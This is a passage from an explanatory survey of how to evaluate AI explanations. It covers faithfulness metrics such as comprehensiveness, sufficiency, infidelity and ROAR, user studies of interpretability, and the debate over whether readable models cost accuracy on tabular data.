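*Comprehensiveness* should be high, because removing the features that mattered should lower the score. *Sufficiency* should be low, because those features alone should support the output. Low sufficiency is much weaker than a solver's proof of a sufficient reason, because it tests only one altered input, while a proof covers every such input. For text, testers often average each measure over several sizes of R, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

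Both measures require the assessor to decide what "without" means. In the loan example, if a removed feature is set to 0, removing debt changes the refused applicant's score by 0.2 and removing employment changes it by 0. If a removed feature is replaced by its average of ½, each removal changes the score by 0.1. The choice also affects which explanation looks better. The table takes 1 minus the loan score as the support for the refusal:

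| Features named | Comprehensiveness, removed = 0 | Sufficiency, removed = 0 | Comprehensiveness, removed = average | Sufficiency, removed = average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| Employment | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Debt and employment | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.15 |

The sufficiency values are negative because removing the applicant's high income makes a refusal more likely. Adding employment to an explanation that already names debt makes no difference when removed inputs are replaced with zeros, but it improves the explanation on both measures when they are replaced with averages. An assessor who reports that an explanation "scored 0.2 on comprehensiveness" therefore has to report the replacement value too, just as an attribution has to be reported with its reference input.

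Removal also creates off-distribution inputs, so a fall in the score may be a reaction to the gaps that it leaves.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can lead to different conclusions about the same components. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a court case involved, then trained a second version with a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The two versions were about equally accurate. When the researchers kept the 10% of tokens that SHAP ranked highest and masked the rest, sufficiency was worse in the second version in all five training runs, with an average of 0.180 compared with 0.128 in the first. Comprehensiveness hardly changed, so an assessor who used only that measure would have concluded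 that the explanations were as faithful as before.

It is unclear what the change in sufficiency means. In the original version, keeping 10% of the tokens gave almost the same sufficiency as keeping 1%, which suggests that the measure depended more on the masking than on which tokens remained. SHAP used only 128 samples per text, for texts of up to 512 tokens, so its rankings were probably noisy. Integrated gradients showed a change in the same direction, so sampling noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the penalty may have changed how the model reacts to masked text without making SHAP's account of the model less faithful.

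### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the names of the important features. *Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also checks the size of the attributions:

infidelity = average over changes c of [φ·c − (s(x) − s(x − c))]²

Here φ is the list of attributions, and c is a change that the assessor subtracts from the input. The attributions predict that the score will fall by φ·c, and it actually falls by s(x) − s(x − c). An infidelity of 0 means that every prediction was right.

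In the loan example, let s be the loan score and let the assessor flip each of the refused applicant's features in turn. The gradient, +0.3 for income, −0.2 for debt and +0.2 for employment, predicts all three changes exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The LIME coefficients given earlier have an infidelity of 0.001. The Shapley values against all applicants have a much higher infidelity, 0.034, because the formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, as if it were an effect per unit. Dividing each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its average converts it into an effect per unit and lowers the infidelity to 0.002, so the score depends heavily on how the assessor reads the attribution.

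The result of the check also depends on which changes the assessor makes, because an attribution that is perfect for single changes can fail for joint ones. If the assessor flips income and employment together, the score falls by 0.3, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.1.

### Removal followed by retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to solve the off-distribution problem. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for image classifiers. The tester computes attributions for every training and test picture, replaces the most important pixels with a constant value, trains a new network on the altered pictures, and calculates

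loss of accuracy = accuracy of the original network − accuracy of the retrained network

The loss should be larger than after removing the same number of pixels at random. Because the new network was trained on pictures with the same kind of gaps, any loss should come from missing information rather than from a mismatch with the training pictures.

The weakness is that the result describes the retrained network. Suppose the loan data include the tax feature T, which always equals income, but the loan formula uses only income. A correct explanation ranks income first and tax last. If the tester removes income and retrains, the new model can use tax instead without losing accuracy, so the correct explanation appears wrong. Similarly, neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much of the same information. The gaps left by removed pixels can also be informative, since a blank area in the shape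 of a bird still shows that the photograph contained a bird.

ROAR therefore suits a developer who wants to know which features carry information that the other features don't provide. It is a poor test of whether one applicant's explanation is faithful. It also takes a lot of computation, because each explanation method and each share of removed pixels requires training a new network.

### Stability under small input changes

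A stability check makes small changes to the input and measures how much the explanation changes:

instability = largest value, over inputs x′ near x, of |φ(x′) − φ(x)| / |x′ − x|

If two nearly identical applicants get the same score but very different explanations, at least one of the explanations may be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies in which attackers manipulated saliency maps, so comparing explanations for similar inputs can also matter for security.

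However, a stable explanation can be unfaithful. An explanation that gives every feature the same number for every input is perfectly stable but gives no information about the component. A faithful explanation may have to change abruptly between similar inputs. Suppose the loan component counts an income of €40,000 or more as high. Long employment adds 0.2 to the score of someone who earns €40,000 but nothing to the score of someone who earns €39,999. A method that gave both people similar attributions for employment would be more stable but less faithful.

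An assessor can make the check more informative by also running the component on the changed inputs. If the outputs stay the same but the explanation changes sharply, the assessor should examine the explanation method more closely, though the component may have switched to another rule that gives the same score. The assessor should also rerun the method on the unchanged input to measure how much its explanations vary at random. The ratio depends on how the assessor measures distance, so it can't be compared between studies that use different units.

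### Planted ground truth

All these checks are indirect because the true explanation is unknown. A tester can avoid this by building a case where it is known. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) describes an early example that used 1,000 rows of synthetic data with four features. The label was a weighted sum of the features, so the weights served as the true explanation.

This approach assumes that the trained model learned the rule that generated the labels, but it may not have. A model trained on the loan data could use tax status instead of income and still label every applicant correctly. An explanation that correctly named tax status would then fail the check. Building a known rule into the model itself, as in the sealed loan formula, is safer.

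Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used readable models to test measures of whether an explanation is true of a model. They trained decision trees on 50,000 synthetic pictures of circles, squares and crosses, labelled according to how many of each shape a picture contained. For each of 2,000 further pictures, they listed the pixels the tree used to reach its output and weighted them by how much the tree's test of each pixel had helped to separate the training cases. They treated this list as a perfect explanation and scored it with four common measures.

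| Measure | Value the study treats as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The two faithfulness measures correlate attributions with the change in output when parts of the picture are removed. *Region perturbation* removes regions in order of importance and averages the fall in the output. Although the explanation was perfect, none of the measures gave it a perfect score. Three of the four did much worse on the textured background, where a blacked-out patch looks unlike the rest of the picture. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current measures are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

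The results on textured pictures are good evidence that off-distribution inputs make removal measures less reliable. The results on the black background are harder to interpret, because the "perfect" explanation shows which pixels the tree used, while the measures test what happens when pixels change. If a pixel the tree used is already black, blacking it out changes nothing, just as setting the refused applicant's employment to 0 changes nothing. Also, region perturbation is an average fall in the output, so its highest possible value depends on the starting output and need not be exactly 1.

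### When the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that three of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

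| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution ranks first on a different criterion. A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. B has the best sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone give a score of 7, while features 1 and 2 alone give only 1. C has the best comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2. The component behaves normally, in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

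To show where such disagreements come from, the researchers write a criterion as three choices, in a formula that they call the *faithfulness functional*:

faithfulness = aggregation, over the chosen comparisons, of the assessment of each comparison

The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the component. The *assessment rule* determines which response counts in the explanation's favour. The *aggregation* combines the assessments into one number. The researchers rewrite eight criteria in this form, including these five:

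| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | Squared gap between predicted and actual fall, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by reference values | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Fall in the score | Mean (of one comparison) |
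| Region perturbation | Top-ranked regions removed step by step | Fall in the score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the named features removed | Fall in the score, with a minus sign | Mean (of one comparison) |

Comprehensiveness and region perturbation use the same assessment rule but make different comparisons. The functional covers only checks that leave the model fixed, so it excludes ROAR and would also exclude weight randomization.

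Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria disagree because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of features can mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it, and these claims need different tests. Whoever tests an explanation has to justify the choice of test by the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that apply to it. For US notices of credit refusal, the case they study, these considerations support comparing the applicant with the standard for approval but don't settle how to treat interactions. Sun likewise argues that no single measure is enough for all tasks.

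Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that the measures don't work. They want better measures, tested on models whose explanations are known. They also cite two earlier attempts to test the measures against lists of conditions. In one, the researchers judged two common measures unreliable, and in the other, they found that none of ten was perfect.

Both sides are right, but about different problems. A component's response to a half-blackened picture is meaningless whatever the context, so a well-justified criterion can still give bad measurements. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this kind of measurement error. But better measurements would not remove the disagreement in the four-feature example, where every number is already exact. An assessor should therefore state what the explanation is supposed to show, choose the criterion that tests this, and try that criterion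 on a component with a known answer. The assessor should choose before seeing any results, because a supplier could otherwise report whichever of the eight criteria makes its explanations look best.

### Predictions by a language model

Removal measures need a list of features or numbers, so they don't apply directly to an explanation in ordinary sentences. An assessor can instead test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the component will do. Researchers have used people to make these predictions, but a language model is cheaper. The components in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) are three programs that play Crafter, a game in which a character gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The researchers rewarded one program for finding diamonds, one for collecting items and one for not attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game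 is not enough to predict their actions.

The benchmark contains 41 scenarios, each with a program, a game state and a question, such as why the program made a pickaxe instead of a sword. It scores an explanation as follows:

1. A language model reads the game state, the question and the explanation.
2. It writes five predictions, each with a change to the game state and the action that the program should then take according to the explanation.
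3. Software makes each change and runs the program.
4. The score is the share of predictions that match the program's actual action.

The language model thus writes the tests but doesn't decide whether the predictions are right.

Kim and colleagues used the benchmark to evaluate their own method, FAX, in which a language model drafts an explanation and then checks it. FAX splits the draft into separate claims and tests doubtful ones on the program. If the draft attributes the pickaxe to a plan to gather iron, for instance, FAX can remove the iron and see whether the action changes. It then drops or rewrites the claims that fail. These are the average scores over three runs:

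| Method | Share of predictions correct | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Results of several explanation tools, shown directly | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without explanation tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no claim tests | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review and rewrite | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency was almost unrelated to faithfulness. Asking the language model to review and rewrite its draft didn't help, so the improvement seems to come from the tests. In a separate comparison that started from identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher than this general review and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

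The advantage may be smaller than it looks. The language model bases its predictions on the explanation, so a few simple claims lead to easier tests than an account of a long-term plan. FAX also runs the same kind of tests as the benchmark, and its explanations may report results that the predicting model could reuse. In a related experiment on tables, the researchers gave such copied predictions less credit, but in the game any matching action gets full credit. They also did not include a control method that could query the program equally often without testing specific claims. The score of 0.46 is useful for comparing methods under this procedure, but it does not mean that 46% of the statements in an explanation are true.

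The experiment on tabular data shows how the predicting model's prior knowledge of the subject can distort this check. The data covered diabetes, credit and re-offending, and random explanations would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to the component scored 0.74, ahead of FAX at 0.70. It could infer, for instance, that high glucose raises the predicted risk of diabetes. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the components. FAX scored 0.71 on the new components, while the language model without access fell to 0.60 according to the paper's tables, or 0.68 according to its text. An assessor who uses this kind of check should therefore also measure how well the language model predicts without any explanation.

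The researchers used language models from only one family and did not check whether people could make the same predictions. The approach also needs inputs that the assessor can edit. FAX used about 39,000 tokens per question, compared with 15,000 without the claim tests.

### What a readable model still needs

Most of these checks measure the gap between a component and a separate explanation of it. The loan formula has no such gap, because the explanation is the arithmetic that produces the score. Randomizing the weights would automatically change the explanation, and removing features would only confirm what the formula already shows. For the same reason, an assessor doesn't need to estimate the infidelity of a short rule list.

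The assessor still has to check that the published model is the one in use. The simplest way is to submit a sample of applications to the live component and compare its scores and decisions with those calculated by hand. The sample should include salaries just above and below the threshold for high income, since an error in pre-processing would show up there.

An assessor should also check the labels given to concepts, to prototypes, and to the internal features that Elhadri and colleagues name with rules. Concept bottleneck models still need the rounding and correction tests for leakage. For a prototype labelled as a bird's head, an assessor could change the lighting or the background and see whether the prototype still matches.

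Any summary of a readable model is a separate explanation and can misrepresent the model, as the purified employment curve does for applicants with low incomes. Comparing the summary's predictions with the model's scores for those applicants would reveal the mistake. An assessor who wants to draw conclusions about the data, not just this model, should also retrain the model several times to see whether weight shifts between correlated features.

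## Checking that people can use what they are shown

A faithful explanation can still mislead its reader about the component. The refused loan applicant, for example, could see a correct attribution of zero for employment and conclude that staying longer in the job wouldn't help. To find out whether people can use an explanation, researchers have to give them a task and see how well they do it.

### Tasks that test understanding

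In *forward simulation*, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the component's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines *counterfactual simulation* as predicting what the component will do with a changed input after seeing the original input, output and explanation. For example, a loan officer might predict whether the refused applicant would get the loan if they had long employment. Kim and colleagues had a language model make such predictions, but that doesn't show what a loan officer would understand.

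Both tasks need a baseline. In the loan example, someone who always predicts a refusal is right 62.5% of the time without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares how well people and language models predict another language model's behaviour with and without its explanations:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A negative gain means the explanation misled its readers. A gain near zero can mean that the explanation was useless or that readers could already predict the behaviour.

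Another weakness of forward simulation is that the explanation may give the answer away. Attributions and their starting value add up to the score, so participants could get every loan score right by adding these numbers, while learning nothing about how the component works. Counterfactual simulation largely avoids this because the explanation describes the old output, not the new one they have to predict.

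Another design tests whether people notice the component's errors. Participants see a mix of right and wrong outputs and decide which to correct. The right outputs are necessary because, without them, someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Accepting wrong outputs is called *over-reliance*.

Researchers can also measure whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. This takes three groups: people who decide alone, people who see the component's output, and people who see the output with an explanation. Without the second group, researchers could credit the explanation with an improvement that came from seeing the output.

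### A readable and a sealed version of the same model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used most of these designs in four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. The simpler version used two features:

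price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the prediction. The two versions gave almost identical predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Another group had no model. Participants guessed the predictions of the readable two-feature model more accurately than those of the other versions, by about 0.9 standard deviations (a large effect, converted from the study's test statistics). The readable eight-feature model was the hardest of the four to predict, so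 showing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them.

Better guesses did not lead to better decisions. People with the readable two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the sealed eight-feature model. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments the model alone was more accurate than people who adjusted its predictions. Any of the four versions improved estimates by about 1.1 standard deviations compared with having no model, and the choice of version made little difference.

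The third experiment looked at this more closely with a measure called *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the transparent two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature one, or between black-box predictions labeled "model" and those labeled "human expert".

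The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. To test whether people noticed the mistakes this causes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-feature model priced at $1,516,000. The table shows how much further people with a sealed model moved from this prediction than people with a readable one, again converted from the test statistics.

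| Experiment | Before the final estimate, participants | Extra correction with a sealed model (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | guessed the model's prediction | 0.19 |
| 2 (prices cut to a tenth) | guessed the model's prediction | 0.34 |
| 3 | estimated every price before seeing the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | saw the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | read that the apartment was unusual | 0.00 |

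Readability therefore made people worse at correcting the error in three of the five comparisons and made no difference in the other two. The effect is modest. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen participant with the sealed model would correct more than one with the readable model about 60% of the time. The apartment was fictional, so the study couldn't measure how close people came to a true price.

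A second test apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People without a model made better estimates than people with one, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The evidence about readability is harder to interpret here. In the first experiment, people with readable and sealed models moved about equally far from the prediction, yet the study reports much larger price errors for people with readable models. Because the prediction was far too high, people who moved equally far from it should have made nearly equal errors.

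Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the strange layout because the coefficients overloaded them with information. The fourth experiment supports this, since the gap disappeared when participants were warned about the layout. They also considered anchoring, because participants in the first two experiments could see their own guess of the model's prediction while giving their final estimate. But anchoring can't be the whole cause, because the fourth experiment left out the guess and the gap was at least as large when there was no warning.

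The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases and asking for the user's own estimate first. A warning requires software that recognises unusual cases, which the researchers didn't need because they had built theirs by hand. The benefit of a first estimate may also fade with experience. In a pilot where people estimated one apartment at a time, those with the readable two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the model's prediction, which they had not yet seen. They had probably learned the formula, so a loan officer who knows the loan formula well may not provide an independent check on it.

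### Whether truer explanations help more

Most methods for checking explanations measure faithfulness, on the assumption that a more faithful explanation is also more useful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption with 200 participants. They simulated an AI that sorted line graphs into two classes, using artificial data so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. A heat map on each graph marked the part that supposedly decided the class. For one group, the heat map overlapped completely with the part that actually decided it; for the other groups, the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%.

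Each participant practised on 20 graphs, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but no lower at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With 51 people in each of these two groups, the study could reliably detect only a difference of a little over half a standard deviation, so a smaller drop in accuracy at 85% remains possible.

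Even with perfect heat maps, only some participants predicted well above chance. Less accurate heat maps reduced the number of people who succeeded instead of lowering everyone's accuracy a little. An average can hide this pattern, since 70% could mean that everyone was right 70% of the time, or that two fifths were always right and the rest were guessing between the two classes. A developer who wants to know how many people an explanation will help should report the spread of results as well as the average.

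Some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it used, so correct predictions are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Small errors in an explanation can still matter to an assessor, despite the flat result below 70%. For example, a heat map can be 85% right but miss the one region the assessor needed to see, the one that shows a sensitive attribute.

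Baer and colleagues used graphs rather than photographs because people can often recognise what is in a photograph and guess the AI's answer without the heat map, much as a language model could predict diabetes from glucose without access to the component. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues review, participants often succeeded even when the heat maps marked the wrong place. Nguyen and colleagues also found no relationship between the maps' computational scores and how well people performed with the AI.

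The review describes two other studies of image explanations with similarly discouraging results. Colin and colleagues had participants learn from saliency maps shown with the AI's outputs, then use the maps to predict its outputs for new pictures. They found no clear link between a method's measured faithfulness and how well people predicted, and in some datasets people did worse with the more faithful methods. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of saliency map on photographs and found that which kind was best depended on whether they used computational scores, people's performance or people's ratings.

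These comparisons don't show that faithfulness is irrelevant, because the maps also differed in complexity and appearance, and the differences in faithfulness were often small. The harm was clearer in experiments with deliberately wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with help from an AI, and misleading explanations lowered accuracy, especially among non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found that wrong explanations of architectural styles made people worse at the task, both with the AI and later when working alone. Both studies measured how well people classified pictures, so the harm could have come from misplaced reliance on the AI rather than from a poor understanding of it.

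Some studies in the review found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's decisions whether or not those decisions were right, while others found that explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. A supplier therefore can't assume that an explanation will help staff catch errors, and the housing experiments show that a readable model may not help either.

### Why reported trust is a poor measure

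Asking people whether they trust or understand a component takes much less effort than testing them, but their answers often don't match what they do. In the first housing experiment, participants rated their confidence in the model's predictions on a five-point scale. The average was 0.25 points higher for the readable two-feature model than for the sealed eight-feature one, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. Yet both groups' own predictions were equally far from the model's. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was only 0.07 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

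Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct. This seriously limits the usefulness of ratings, because readers of a real explanation don't know how correct it is, and assessors would most want a warning when it is flawed. Other studies in their review found that even wrong explanations raised trust, though nonsensical ones sometimes lowered it.

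Higher trust is not clearly a benefit, because a loan officer who trusts a component more is less likely to correct the decision when the component is wrong about an applicant. A survey can still show whether people find an explanation clear or pleasant to use, which affects whether they will read it.

### Auditors, engineers and applicants

The French data protection authority, CNIL, tried two audit tools, IBEX and Algocate, with some of its own staff. Van Quathem's *CNIL tests tools to audit AI systems* says both analyse individual decisions using a system's inputs and outputs. IBEX explains a decision, while Algocate checks whether a decision can be justified against specific standards. Staff used the tools in a theoretical scenario and considered whether the explanations were understandable and helped them understand the system, and whether the tools would make an auditor's work easier.

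The staff said the tools were complex and hard to use in real audits, and some would have preferred a general explanation of how the system works. A local explanation may not hold for other applicants, so an auditor who has to decide whether the lender treats a whole group lawfully would need many local explanations or a global one.

The complaint may partly concern how CNIL set up the trial, since *A Multi-layered Approach for Interactive Black-box Explanations* (Henin and Le Métayer, 2020) presents IBEX with both a local and a global focus. CNIL asked for judgements about the tools but didn't measure whether staff with a tool found more faults than staff without one. The trial is therefore evidence of what auditors want, but not of what helps them.

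The researchers in the housing study designed the misleading apartments by reading the model's coefficients and noticing the high value of a bathroom, and they say this would have been harder with a sealed model. This is the study's most relevant observation for engineers, because an engineer or auditor with time to look for weaknesses is in a similar position, whereas the participants had to price one apartment after another. The example shows that a readable model can help an expert find errors, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about how they used explanations, but the interviews don't show whether the data scientists understood the explanations correctly.

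The housing and heat-map experiments provide the most detailed evidence, mainly about the general public. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the participants in the two groups with the most accurate heat maps had a technical background. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose laypeople partly because models affect them, but nobody in the study stood to lose a home or a loan. Neither experiment tested whether a person can use an explanation to contest a decision or get a better one. Researchers could test this directly by showing a refused applicant the explanation, asking what they would change, and submitting the changed application to the component.

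## What is gained and lost by each route: accuracy, faithfulness, cost and access

By the time an assessor sees a component, its developer has usually chosen between a readable model and a sealed one. In the best-known argument about that choice, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions with serious consequences for people, such as those about parole, bail or medical treatment, should rest on inherently interpretable models and not on sealed models with explanations added afterwards. She claims that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy, and that explanations of sealed models are not reliably faithful. Her argument needs both claims, because if a readable model made many more mistakes, a hospital might reasonably prefer a sealed one that it understood less well.

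### Rudin's claim about accuracy

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy necessarily comes at the expense of interpretability for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already make sense to a person, such as income or age. When such data is well prepared, she writes, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well.

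She also thinks that comparisons on a fixed dataset undervalue readable models. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse. This is her own account of one project, but benchmarks can't test her claim because they hold the data fixed.

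### When many models fit equally well

The theoretical support for Rudin's position starts from the *Rashomon effect*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given class whose error is close to the lowest in that class. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures how common such models are:

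Rashomon ratio = (volume of the Rashomon set) / (volume of the whole class)

If the models can be counted, the volume is their number. The paper argues that when a large share of a class of models fits well, some of the good models are probably simple. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the set contains simpler models, so a developer could know that one exists before searching for it.

In the loan example, there are 256 ways to assign "grant" or "refuse" to the eight kinds of applicant, and nine of them (3.5%) make at most one mistake. Only eight of these rules use no more than one feature. One of the eight, "grant if income is high", makes a single mistake and the rest make more, so the share of good rules among them is 12.5%. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that this share also falls on 19 datasets as decision trees and linear models become more complex.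 For trees, the paper also proves, under assumptions about the features and leaves, that the share is larger when the trees are shallower.

The example also shows why the conclusion is only probable. If the lender accepts no mistakes, the large class still contains one suitable rule, but the small class contains none. Near-ties are more likely when chance plays a large part, as it does in loan repayment, because then no model can predict the outcome perfectly.

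An equally accurate simple model is a reason to replace the sealed one, but it doesn't explain the sealed one. Eight of the nine good loan rules make one mistake each, all on different kinds of applicant. "Grant if income is high" is wrong only about the refused applicant in the running example. Similarly, the three-rule list suggests that courts could do without COMPAS, but it doesn't explain why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a high score.

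### Accuracy on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 training runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data, though black-box models could still be slightly more accurate on average. Three of the researchers had helped to develop IGANN, an additive neural network that did well in the comparison.

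Eisenberg and colleagues, whose method fits a local linear rule for each case, published a much larger comparison that includes their own model. The table below shows average accuracy on four collections of classification datasets. CatBoost is a widely used form of boosted trees, and TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model.

| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | Eisenberg and colleagues' model | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
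|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 81.7% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

Averaged over all 386 evaluations, the EBM is 1.1 percentage points behind CatBoost and 3.5 behind TabICLv2. A gap of 1.1 points means about eleven more wrong decisions per thousand. Logistic regression is 6.1 points behind CatBoost, so the choice of readable model affects accuracy more than the choice between an EBM and boosted trees. The researchers limited training to 1,600 rows per dataset, so the results are weak evidence about larger datasets.

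The gap was wider when the models predicted numbers instead of classes. On 119 regression datasets, the EBM's typical error was 12% higher than CatBoost's and 25% higher than TabICLv2's. Tabular foundation models, which hardly existed when Rudin wrote, make the strong form of her claim harder to defend. Eisenberg and colleagues' own model makes up much of the difference, but only by relying on TabICLv2 to choose which past cases to learn from.

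Averages also hide large differences between datasets. Elhadri and colleagues, again testing a model of their own, scored logistic regression, decision trees and XGBoost, another form of boosted trees, on seven datasets using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight. On a credit dataset with 1,000 cases, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On a dataset of gesture recordings, the better of the two readable models scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. A single column of gesture data probably means less to a person than income or debt, so this doesn't contradict Rudin, who limits her claim to meaningful features. The comparison didn't include EBMs or other additive models, which might have narrowed the gap.

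Koike compared his own additive model with others, mostly at default settings. In his tests, an EBM with pairwise interaction terms predicted Californian house prices slightly better than XGBoost or a neural network did. But on bicycle rentals, the better of those two black-box models had an error about 18% lower than the EBM's.

Together, these results support Rudin's claim that a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, but they don't justify assuming there will be none. A developer can measure the loss on a particular dataset by training both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy.

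### Differences among readable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and shows how much the choice among them matters. It includes no black-box models, so it can't show what a developer gives up by choosing an interpretable one, although its conclusion describes modern interpretable methods as competitive in accuracy.

EBMs ranked first on the 137 regression datasets. *Symbolic regression*, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data, was close behind, and the two did not differ significantly in a direct test. Ordinary linear models came last. When the researchers excluded a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data, the order stayed mostly the same, but decision trees and polynomial models dropped. Properties of a dataset, such as how close it is to linear, predicted fairly well which method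 would perform best.

The methods showed no such order on the 79 classification datasets. EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the results of the others overlapped. The same dataset properties barely helped predict which method performed best. A developer who needs a readable classifier therefore has to try several methods.

Some of the sharpest trade-offs are among interpretable models. Koike's model is easier to describe than an EBM with pair terms, but its error on bicycle rentals was a third higher. On ten datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues' shared linear model was 76.1% accurate alone and 89.9% accurate with local corrections, but the corrections make the method harder to follow. Symbolic regression is an exception because its formulas are short and competitive with EBMs in accuracy.

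Interpretability has no common scale, so nobody can draw a general curve of accuracy against it. Rudin criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows such a curve without data or units on its axes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* measures readability only within each family of models, by counting the terms in linear models and the nodes in trees.

### Images and language

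Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The prototype networks described earlier fit this limited claim because only their last step is readable. Skirzyński and colleagues' concept bottleneck was less accurate than an ordinary network, even on drawings of robots, unless someone corrected its concepts.

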